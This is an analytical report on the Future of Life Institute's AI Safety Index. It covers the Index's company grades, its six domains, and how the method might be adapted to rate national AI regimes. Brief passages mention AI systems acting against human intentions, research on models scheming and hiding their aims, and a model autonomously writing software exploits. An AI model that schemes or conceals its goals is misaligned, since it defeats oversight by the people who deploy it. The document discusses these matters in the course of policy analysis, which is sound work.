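# The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a model for rating governments

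## The Index, its four editions and the question of rating governments

The AI Safety Index (the Index) is a recurring report in which outside experts give the leading AI companies letter grades for how they handle the dangers of their technology. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit organisation, has published four editions since December 2024, and no company has yet earned an overall grade above C+. FLI wrote in the first edition, *AI Safety Index* (2024), that one aim was to help the public "discern genuine safety measures from empty claims". Governments also make claims about AI safety, but the Index does not grade them. How much of its method could be used to grade them depends on which parts work for any rated party rather than only for a handful of similar companies.

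### FLI and its interests

Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, according to *Future of Life Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Volunteers ran the institute at first. FLI says it now has more than twenty full-time staff, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking. Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, is its chair and Aguirre is its chief executive. FLI also works on biotechnology and nuclear weapons, but AI is its main concern.

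The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page lists two donors who matter for its independence. Elon Musk funded FLI's first grant programme in AI safety shortly after the institute was founded, and in 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin made a large unconditional gift, part of which FLI keeps as an endowment. FLI takes no donations from Big Tech. FLI's reviewers gave Musk's company xAI an F in 2026, so his earlier gift does not seem to have made them more lenient.

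FLI's campaigning is a more serious complication. The Future of Life Institute says it engages in policy advocacy in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Two months later, the Winter 2025 edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025) included whether a company had endorsed that statement in the evidence given to reviewers. FLI therefore grades companies in small part on whether they agree with it. The effect on the grades is probably slight, since this is one of 35 items and reviewers can give it little weight. The problem would grow if FLI rated governments, because it would be grading the bodies it lobbies.

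### Frontier developers, catastrophic risk and composite indices

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. For the Summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose companies whose deployed models did well on public benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. It left out Safe Superintelligence Inc., which wants to build AI that matches or exceeds human ability but had not yet deployed a frontier model.

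Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large loss of life, or of a lasting loss of human control, through misuse of AI or through AI systems that act against human intentions. If a terrorist group got expert help from a chatbot in making a biological weapon, that would be misuse. So would an attack on essential computer systems using abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos system. The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50. The wave of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users to kill themselves concerns grave harm, but not catastrophe in this sense. FLI's reviewers grade companies on both kinds of danger, so a rating of governments on catastrophic risk alone would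 be narrower than the Index.

A composite index combines many measurements into one figure for each rated party. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines figures on life expectancy, schooling and income. Most composite indices use a fixed formula. FLI's uses one only for the overall grade, which averages the grades from six subject areas, called domains. Within each domain, the experts read evidence on a number of indicators, each a single question about the company, and decide for themselves how much each one counts.

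### The four editions

The table gives every company's overall grade in each edition, with the numerical score in brackets. FLI uses the US university grading scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 11 December 2024 | 17 July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
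| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
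| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The 2024 column follows the one-page summary, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and the other columns follow the full reports. OpenAI's 2026 grade is in doubt because the scorecard gives a C and the running text a C+. Every other grade in the table is the highest letter whose value the company's score reaches. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 required for a C+, so C is very likely correct.

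All four editions have used six domains, a panel of experts from outside the companies, and American letter grades. Some domain names have changed slightly. The sixth, for example, was "Transparency & Communication" in 2024 and is now "Information Sharing".

The Index covers frontier AI companies plus a few that FLI includes for other reasons, and the list has grown by one with each new edition. FLI added DeepSeek for its technical achievements and its growing influence in China. It added Alibaba Cloud when it began using the top ten of Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, as its starting point. Mistral joined under a rule, set out in the Summer 2026 report, that at least one company must come from each of North America, Europe and Asia. FLI has also kept companies that had fallen behind the frontier, Meta in Winter 2025 and DeepSeek in Summer 2026, each for "one additional iteration"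 because they were still investing heavily.

The indicators changed most between the first two editions, when their number fell from 42 to 33 and FLI shortened the questionnaire it sends to companies. For Winter 2025, FLI dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, one from the UK's AI Security Institute and one from Cisco, because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and three indicators on voluntary commitments: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the pledges companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and FLI's own superintelligence statement. FLI says it kept 32 of 34 indicators, but the Summer 2025 report lists 33, of which 31 remain. The Summer 2026 edition keeps all 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and adds two, on major safety incidents and military use.

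Five of the six original companies scored higher in Summer 2025 than in 2024, with OpenAI up by 0.78. But FLI had changed the questions and part of the panel in between, so the totals in the table don't show how much of the rise came from better conduct. Comparisons between later editions are more reliable. Anthropic's score has moved by only 0.03 across the last three, which is decent evidence that the best overall performance, as this panel sees it, has not changed.

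DeepSeek's scores are harder to interpret. They rose from 0.37 to 1.02, then fell to 0.47. The rise came in the first edition for which FLI gave reviewers a note on Chinese regulation, after conceding in the Summer 2025 report that its method was "rather Western-centric". Z.ai's score rose by 0.50 in the same edition. The note may have helped both companies, though it was still included when both scores fell in 2026.

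### Three questions about a country

A national regime consists of the laws, public bodies, powers and practice by which a country, or the EU, deals with AI risk. In a federal country, it includes the laws of the states or provinces. The American statutes that FLI gave its reviewers as background in 2026 all came from California, New York and Illinois, not Congress. The definition includes practice because the text of a law doesn't show whether anyone is able to use the powers it grants.

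A country's performance on AI safety can mean how safe its companies are, how good its rules are, or how well the state itself could act in an emergency. The Index measures only the safety of companies, so its scores can mislead if they are read as grades for governments. In the Summer 2026 edition, the five American companies average about 1.78 (counting Google DeepMind with its American owner) and the three Chinese ones 0.74, while Mistral, the only European company, scores 0.33. These figures would rank the EU last among governments, but the Future of Life Institute calls the EU "a leader in AI safety regulation" and lists Mistral's last place among its key findings under the heading "European dissonance".

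The dissonance is weaker than its name suggests, because it rests on a single company that was included in the Index for its location, and because European rules also apply to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. FLI notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks (their policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them) as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some of the benefit of European law may therefore appear in the grades of American companies. Those companies' scores range from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.65 for xAI under the same federal government, so a national average hides most of what the Index found.

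A country's regulations also affect the grades of its own companies. In Winter 2025 the reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. In 2026 FLI wrote that the rating of each of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". The reviewers were therefore partly grading the work of the Chinese state, which the scorecard does not record separately.

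A government with few rules on frontier AI can still be able to act in an emergency. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos. According to the Summer 2026 report, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, under an export-control directive that cited national security. A similar intervention followed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that OpenAI at first limited the model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities, and opened it to the public on 9 July. A reviewer grading American rules on frontier AI in the spring of 2026 would have found little federal law to credit, and could easily have missed that the government was able to use trade law to stop a leading model in less than a week.

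The government's speed is not enough to judge how well it acted, because officials can issue an order quickly without understanding the danger or having a plan for lifting the order. A suspension also works best on a model that runs on the company's own servers, and would do much less about one whose files anyone can already download.

### Why anyone would grade the rules and the state

The Index's own findings supply much of the case for rating governments. In 2024 the reviewers held that companies could not resist the profit incentive to cut corners on safety without independent oversight. In the Summer 2025 report FLI blamed the widening gap between careful and careless companies partly on the lack of a "common regulatory floor". By Summer 2026 it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached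 a danger line, some of them by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A company that will stop only if its rivals stop needs someone with authority over all of them, which means the government within one country or several governments in agreement across borders. A scorecard that rates only companies therefore leaves out the governments that could change the terms on which those companies compete.

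Some companies also rely directly on the state. Z.ai told FLI in 2025 that it was willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency, and FLI counted this as progress at the time. Seven months later, in the Summer 2026 edition, the panel said that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". Both judgements can be right, but neither is complete without knowing how good the authorities are, because a company's plan to follow official instructions in an emergency is only as good as the state's own plan.

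Grades for governments would also cover more countries than grades for companies. Most countries have no frontier developer to grade, but they still have rules for the AI that people use within their borders, and they would have to respond if a foreign system caused a disaster there.

### When a feature of the Index transfers

A feature of the Index transfers to governments only if applying it to a state helps readers tell regimes that handle catastrophic risk well from those that do not. The feature may be an indicator, a way of gathering evidence, a grading procedure, or the pressure that a published grade puts on its recipient.

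FLI applied a similar standard to its own indicators. For the Summer 2025 edition, it chose indicators that revealed real differences in what companies invest in and care about, focused on measures in place rather than promises, had public evidence available, were clearly defined, and could reward exceptional practice. An indicator that meets these conditions for companies may not meet them for states. For example, companies could choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, and some refused. Giving the EU credit for endorsing its own code would not be useful, and other governments cannot sign it.

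The same indicator can measure different things in companies and governments. Whistleblower protection is a strong indicator for AI companies because few of them publish a policy. But many governments have had general whistleblower laws for years, for reasons unrelated to AI, so a government could pass without having done anything about catastrophic risk. The indicator for governments would have to measure protection specifically for people who report dangers in AI development.

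Other features of the Index apply to governments with little change. In 2026 FLI complained that it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the consent of top executives. Asking which government office may order the withdrawal of a dangerous model, and on what evidence, is at least as revealing, and the answers differ from country to country.

The test can also give different results for rules and for emergency capacity. Statutes are public, so reviewers can grade them much as they now grade safety frameworks. Governments often keep their contingency plans secret, so a grade for emergency capacity would need other evidence, such as the results of exercises or past interventions.

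## The six domains on which companies are graded

Understanding the questions the Index uses to grade companies helps in applying them to governments. The table gives the best and worst grades in each of the six domains since Summer 2025.

| Domain (indicators in 2026) | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | Anthropic C+; xAI, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek F | Anthropic, OpenAI B; xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud D | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind C+; Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral F |
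| Current harms (9) | OpenAI B; DeepSeek D- | Anthropic C+; xAI F | Anthropic B-; xAI, Mistral F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | Anthropic, OpenAI C; Zhipu AI, DeepSeek F | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind C+; DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud F | Anthropic B-; DeepSeek, Mistral F |
| Existential safety (4) | Anthropic D; five companies F | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind D; five companies F | Anthropic, OpenAI D+; six companies F |
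| Governance and accountability (4) | Anthropic A-; Meta D- | Anthropic B-; xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek D | Anthropic B; Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral F |
| Information sharing (10) | Anthropic A-; DeepSeek F | Anthropic A-; Meta D- | Anthropic B+; DeepSeek, Mistral D- |

In the Summer 2025 index, FLI gave DeepSeek a D for current harms in one table and a D- in another. DeepSeek's score of 0.85 in that domain fits the D-.

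### Risk assessment

This domain covers whether a company tests its flagship model for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders can check the results. Three indicators assess the company's own work: which dangers it tests for, how hard it tries to bring out the model's full abilities, and whether it runs human uplift trials (controlled experiments on how much AI helps people do something harmful). The rest cover independent review of those tests, external testing before release, and rewards for people who report safety flaws.

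The index has detailed evidence only where companies publish it. In its Summer 2026 grading sheet, the file of evidence that reviewers read before they grade, the Future of Life Institute lists nine items on biological and chemical danger for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One is a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols that compares the model with twelve PhD scientists. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned". Those companies may have run tests in private, but reviewers have no published results to credit.

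In Summer 2025, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism, and only Anthropic had run a human uplift trial. No company had one for its flagship model in Winter 2025 or Summer 2026. Anthropic had run two such trials on Claude Opus 4.6 by Summer 2026, but FLI assessed the later Opus 4.7. Credit for this indicator therefore depends partly on which model is the flagship when FLI collects evidence.

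The indicator for pre-deployment external testing measures whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model before its release. Such testing can reveal a lot or very little, depending on how the company does it. FLI draws on the companies' published documents and on six questions in its survey. In 2026 it reworded two of the survey's questions to find out whether each evaluator had financial, governance or commercial ties to the company.

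OpenAI has the strongest record on who its outside testers are and how deeply they test. For GPT-5.5, they included the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI also gave outside researchers versions of the model that refuse fewer requests, which matters because a refusal can hide what a model can do. By contrast, one reviewer thought Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint".

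Companies also differ in how freely they let external testers publish. Reviewers discounted OpenAI's and Anthropic's external tests in Summer 2025 because the testers had to sign non-disclosure agreements. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all acknowledged limits on what testers could publish before deployment, and that Google DeepMind paid its testers. Z.ai was the only company that let evaluators publish without censorship, and it had external tests done before using a model widely inside the company. Z.ai was praised for this but got only a D+ for the domain because it disclosed so little about its own tests. In 2026 it got an F, and FLI didn't explain in its findings for the domain what happened to the earlier credit.

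Even OpenAI, the leader, has a weakness in the timing of its tests. It disclosed in 2026 that external testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, by which time a dangerous model could already have done harm inside the company. No other company disclosed when its external tests took place relative to internal use, so OpenAI may look worse only because it was more open. A top grade would presumably require capable testers with full access and no financial ties, who finish before internal use begins and publish what they find, and no company comes close to meeting all of these conditions.

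### Current harms

The current harms domain covers how models behave in practice and how companies treat the people affected by them. It relies on outside measurements more than any other domain. Stanford researchers supply two benchmarks, HELM Safety and HELM AIR. The other benchmarks are TrustLLM, an academic benchmark of trustworthiness, and a set from the Center for AI Safety, which ran its tests on the newest models to help FLI. The remaining indicators concern protection against fine-tuning (further training that can strip out a model's safeguards), watermarks on AI-generated content, user privacy, safety incidents and military use.

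OpenAI led this domain in Summer 2025, when attackers got past DeepSeek's safeguards unusually often. In Winter 2025, xAI fell from D+ to F after very poor results on HELM AIR. Anthropic led that edition but lost some credit because in August 2025 it began to train on users' conversations by default, as every other company already did.

The domain counts the release of model weights, the files that let anyone run and alter a model, both for and against companies. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 panel criticised Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek for releasing theirs, because malicious users can remove the safety protections. The panel also gave them credit for privacy, because people can run the models on their own machines. The existential safety domain counts the same releases as support for outside safety research, which two reviewers questioned in Winter 2025. Anyone rating only catastrophic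 risk would need to decide whether releasing weights is good or bad overall.

In 2026 the reviewers gave heavy weight to reported harms alongside the benchmarks. They cited reports that xAI's Grok had produced sexual images of minors, and they counted lawsuits over suicides against OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the new indicator on military use did little to help compare the companies, because the reviewers explicitly weighed military use for only one of the nine, Anthropic. FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military work, while xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence partnerships.

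### Safety frameworks

In this domain, the reviewers grade each company's published safety framework. The four indicators cover how the company identifies risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds, what protections those thresholds trigger, and who has the authority to act.

Companies without a framework did badly from the start. Zhipu AI, which had promised a framework at the Seoul summit but not published it, got an F in Summer 2025. Among companies with frameworks, the usual weakness is a poor link between thresholds and decisions. xAI set some numerical thresholds, but reviewers found no procedure for deciding about deployment when one is crossed. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. One reviewer in Summer 2025 gave extra weight to protections and authority, arguing that understanding a risk matters little if nobody has the power to act on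 it.

By 2026 Anthropic had the most detailed framework, with defined risk tiers, a named officer responsible for the policy, and outside review of its risk reports. Its grade rose to B-. But FLI found that companies rarely use quantitative thresholds, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a company should have acted.

FLI took the four headings from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. In Summer 2025 it used SaferAI's whole assessment of the frameworks, and FLI's reviewers reached different scores by weighting the parts differently. Since Winter 2025 FLI has used SaferAI's indicators, but its own panel has done all the scoring. SaferAI shared its underlying evidence for the 2026 edition. This saves FLI much specialist work, but anything SaferAI overlooks is likely to be missing from the Index.

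Two academic schemes go into more detail. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators, and suggests grading each criterion from A to F. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria under the same four headings that the Index uses. The best framework scored 35%.

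The 65 criteria are more useful to a company that wants to know what to fix. FLI's four headings are easier for a general reader to follow, but with them each reviewer has to decide how heavily to weigh a missing pause rule against a well-written chapter on risk identification. The Index most needs the 2024 rubric's question about whether a company will follow its own policy, as what happened to the pause commitments shows.

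### Existential safety

Existential safety covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its indicators are the company's strategy, controls on models used internally, safety research and support for outside researchers. For the research indicator, FLI uses a tracker from AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, and adds newer work and companies that the tracker leaves out. AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025, so FLI had to cover more than eight months itself for the 2026 edition.

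No company has done well. The text of the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index gives the highest grade as C-, but the highest grade in its table is a D+.

The strategy indicator measures whether a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, has published a credible and detailed plan for preventing catastrophe. The plan should cover governance and how the company will keep the AI aligned with human intentions and under control. The evidence is mainly companies' published strategies and research, their safety frameworks and their answers to FLI's survey. A chief executive's statements of concern count for little without concrete plans.

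Very little separates a D from an F. In Summer 2025, Google DeepMind got a D-. Reviewers described its safety documentation as well thought out and serious about monitoring, but found no solid basis in it for judging the risk acceptably low. OpenAI got an F after losing most of its safety researchers and failing to meet its commitments to Superalignment, its programme for controlling AI smarter than humans. DeepSeek had published no relevant research and scored zero.

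One reviewer that summer said that to earn a good grade, companies "need to show that risks are actually below an acceptable threshold". None had a plan for doing so. The standard is demanding because there is no agreed way to calculate the chance of losing control of a system that does not yet exist. But the companies say they intend to build such systems within the decade, so it seems fair to ask how they would know when it was safe to go ahead.

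In 2026 the reviewers still found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Those three scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. A D+ in this domain therefore reflects a company's research output more than its plan.

The panel also changed its emphasis on research. In Summer 2025 a reviewer praised Anthropic's work on scheming, where a model hides its real aims, because it made the company's commitment to detecting misalignment more credible. In 2026 a reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". Both points are reasonable, but together they leave a company unsure how much credit it would get for better detection.

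### Governance and accountability

This domain covers a company's legal form and its treatment of employees who raise concerns. Anthropic's A- in Summer 2025 was among the highest domain grades any company has received. Reviewers credited its status as a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to reduce pressure for short-term profit. xAI was also a public benefit corporation, but had not shown that this status made any difference to safety.

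Anthropic's fall to B- in Winter 2025 may be partly due to FLI moving lobbying from this domain to information sharing in that edition. Anthropic had done well on lobbying, which the Summer 2025 panel had given significant weight.

One of the four remaining indicators covers company structure, and the other three cover whistleblowing: whether the company's policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. FLI judges the quality of a policy against international best practice and the particular needs of AI safety. A nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers helped with the research. The survey has 16 questions on whistleblowing, more than on any other subject.

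In Summer 2025, OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the press exposed the policy's restrictive non-disparagement terms. In Winter 2025, Google DeepMind still had no public policy but received the highest assessment for policy quality because it gave detailed survey answers. Its grade for the domain was only a C-. By Summer 2026, Anthropic had also published its policy, and Meta had shared details of its own.

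The better whistleblowing policies offer several ways to report a concern, including anonymously, and some protection against retaliation. They also cover dangers specific to AI, such as a breach of the company's safety framework or a misleading statement to a regulator. But even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and on checks that the system works.

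A company with a good policy can still treat its staff badly. Meta's policy scored reasonably well in 2026, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. FLI found no reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. The lack of reports could mean that employees can speak up safely or that none have dared to.

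### Information sharing

The largest domain measures how open companies are about their models and the risks, and how they try to influence regulation. Two indicators cover whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a description of how the model should behave. Five cover voluntary cooperation, including signing the EU's code of practice and reporting to the G7. Two of those five are answering FLI's own survey and endorsing its superintelligence statement. The remaining indicators cover incident reporting, openness about extreme risks and lobbying on safety laws.

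Anthropic has led throughout, and in 2026 it was the only company to share both its system prompt and a behaviour specification. None of the seven companies in the Summer 2025 edition had a concrete public process for telling governments about critical incidents. Governments can close this gap by making reports compulsory, as China has done.

Lobbying is especially useful evidence because it lets reviewers compare what leaders say with what their companies do. Google DeepMind's chief executive often talks about extreme risks, yet Google lobbied against or opposed SB 53 and SB 1047, two California AI safety bills. Meta's D- in Winter 2025 reflected its leaders' dismissal of existential risk and its aggressive lobbying. Its grade rose to D+ in 2026, when reviewers noticed a change of attitude after a leadership reshuffle.

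### What the indicators measure

FLI groups its indicators into domains by subject, not by the kind of evidence they use. A promise to stop training a dangerous model and a record of having tested one can both raise a company's grade, but they support very different conclusions. The counts below come from this report's own classification of the 37 indicators in the Summer 2026 edition, based on FLI's definitions.

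| Domain | Promise | Practice | Structure | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Current harms | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 21 | 4 | 5 |

A promise here includes any published plan or declared position, such as a signature on the EU's code. A practice is something the company does, and a structure determines who has authority or how staff can raise concerns. The measured outcomes are the four sets of benchmarks and the record of safety incidents. Some classifications are debatable, such as counting a whistleblowing policy as structure when it also contains promises not to retaliate. Reclassifying a few indicators would still leave practices as the largest category by a wide margin.

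That is to FLI's credit, since it set out to reward what companies do over what they say. But the advantage is smaller than it looks, because FLI learns about many practices from the companies themselves and can't verify their accounts. The five indicators that measure outcomes also count for less than the totals suggest, because they are all in one domain. If reviewers weighted every indicator within a domain equally, outcomes would make up about 9% of the overall grade and promises about 22%.

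Companies can back away from their promises, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did with their pause commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

A reasonable argument for such conditions is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But if every leading company waits for the others, none will stop. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, all stopped together on terms that outsiders could verify. The proposals did not define what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to lift it.

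The grades barely reflected the retreat. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition. Meta's rose from D+ to C-, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. The most likely explanation is that the frameworks became more detailed in other respects and reviewers gave that more weight. Someone who saw only the grades would conclude that Anthropic's and Meta's policies had become more protective, even though the companies had weakened the part that matters most in an emergency.

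Companies were getting credit for promises that nobody could hold them to. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute's panel noted that no framework gave concrete triggers for a pause that outsiders could verify, or a reliable way to enforce one.

Companies can drop practices too, as Anthropic did when it began to train on users' conversations by default. But the company has at least followed the practice, and reviewers can often see when it stops. A promise to pause can earn a company credit for years without requiring it to do anything, and the company can withdraw the promise just before it would have to act. A government can likewise earn credit for a law that no agency has ever enforced, and repeal it just before it would have to enforce it.

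## Which domains have a counterpart in government duties

The Index grades a company on how it handles its own models. Most governments have no frontier model, so governments would have to be graded on what they make companies do and what they can do themselves.

Some of the index's indicators could apply to governments with little change. A company's whistleblowing policy and a country's whistleblower law are both meant to protect people who report danger, and a reviewer can ask the same questions about each. Other indicators would cover the same subject but measure something different. A company earns credit for testing its models for dangerous abilities, while a government would earn credit for having the power to demand such tests and staff who can run them. A few indicators, such as a model's benchmark scores, have no counterpart in government duties.

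### The six domains as duties of a state

| Domain | What the Index looks for in a company | What a government would have to do | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, with outside review | Require tests and audits, or run them itself | Changed |
| Current harms | Good benchmark scores | – | None |
| | Content labels, privacy, protection against fine-tuning | Set rules and enforce them | Changed |
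| | A good record on safety incidents | Investigate incidents and order corrections | Changed |
| | Limits on military use | Publish and keep limits on its own military use | Direct |
| Safety frameworks | Risk thresholds that trigger protections | Require such thresholds and check that companies act on them | Changed |
| | A named person or body with authority to act | Name the office that can stop a model | Direct |
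| Existential safety | A plan for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | A national plan for the same event | Direct |
| | Controls on models in internal use | Power to inspect internal use | Changed |
| | Safety research and support for outside researchers | Publish and fund safety research | Direct |
| Governance and accountability | A whistleblowing policy and a good record | A whistleblower law and a good record | Direct |
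| | A legal form that puts safety before profit | A regulator independent of the industry and its promoters | Changed |
| Information sharing | Published system prompts and behaviour specifications | Require publication | Changed |
| | Signatures on voluntary codes for companies | – | None |
| | Reports of serious incidents | Receive the reports, act on them and publish what it can | Changed |
| | Support for safety laws | Pass the laws | Changed |

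A government could sometimes do better than any company in risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute warns that companies may publish little about their biological tests, arguing that the details could help an attacker. A public testing body with security clearance could see the full results and tell the public whether they support the company's conclusion.

A rating limited to catastrophic risk could drop most of the current harms domain, because a country could have excellent rules on content labels and privacy and still be unprepared for an AI-designed pandemic. The part most worth keeping concerns model weights. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had all published the full weights of their flagship models by June 2026 without tamper-resistant safeguards. Reviewers would need to ask whether a government has any rule for a model too dangerous to publish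 this way, since published weights cannot be recalled.

For safety frameworks, a government can set one threshold for every company, which companies can't do alone. The Future of Life Institute's evidence shows that their current thresholds differ widely. Anthropic's compliance framework counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A legal threshold would also be harder for a company to weaken in response to a competitor weakening its own.

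Existential safety has the most direct counterpart in government duties, but it is probably where governments have done the least. A government's plan would need to cover what evidence would lead it to stop development, who would decide, and how it would respond if a foreign developer lost control of a system. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 calls for international coordination on loss of control and for regular testing by developers, but it is guidance without legal force. In Europe, the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on AI, heard an overview of a "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe" from one of its authors in November 2026, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, but that is far short of adopting a plan.

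Whistleblowing is the easiest part of the governance domain to apply to governments. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge can report to the EU's AI Office. They can write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. The inbox would do well on FLI's questions about reporting channels. But it can't protect employees from retaliation if their company identifies them anyway, so reviewers would also need to look at the law on retaliation. California's SB 53, for example, protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

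The indicator on company structure changes more. FLI asks whether a company's legal form lets safety prevail over profit. The comparable danger for a regulator is that it also has to promote the industry. The AI Office both enforces the AI Act and works on innovation, and Uuk notes that it reported on both to its advisory forum at the same meeting in November. This is the same kind of tension that the Index looks for in companies, though it doesn't prove a conflict.

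In information sharing, a government would also be rated on how much it discloses about its own work. OpenAI told FLI that some government testers in the US and the UK prefer to keep their full findings private. They may have good reasons, especially for weapons-related tests. But by the standard FLI applies to companies, a government that published nothing would lose marks, and reviewers would have to decide how much secrecy to excuse.

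### Where the grading sheets meet the law

In its 2026 grading sheets, FLI set many indicators beside the matching parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. It gave reviewers these passages as background and said not to use them as a grading standard. Someone rating governments could reverse the comparison and check how much of each indicator the law requires.

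All six risk assessment indicators have some legal match.

| Indicator | EU code of practice | US state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | State-of-the-art evaluations | Published summary of assessments and results (California, New York, Illinois) |
| Bringing out a model's full abilities | State-of-the-art methods | – |
| Human uplift trials | Listed as one possible method | – |
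| Independent review of evaluations | – | Annual audit of compliance (Illinois) |
| External testing before release | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Published statement of how far third parties took part (California, New York, Illinois) |
| Rewards for reporting safety flaws | Listed as one way to monitor a model after release | – |

A legal duty can cover the same subject as the index but require much less. The three state laws require a company to say how far outside evaluators were involved, so it could comply by truthfully reporting that there were none. The EU code goes further and commits its signatories to outside evaluation. But a signatory may skip it if the model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The code mentions uplift trials only as an example.

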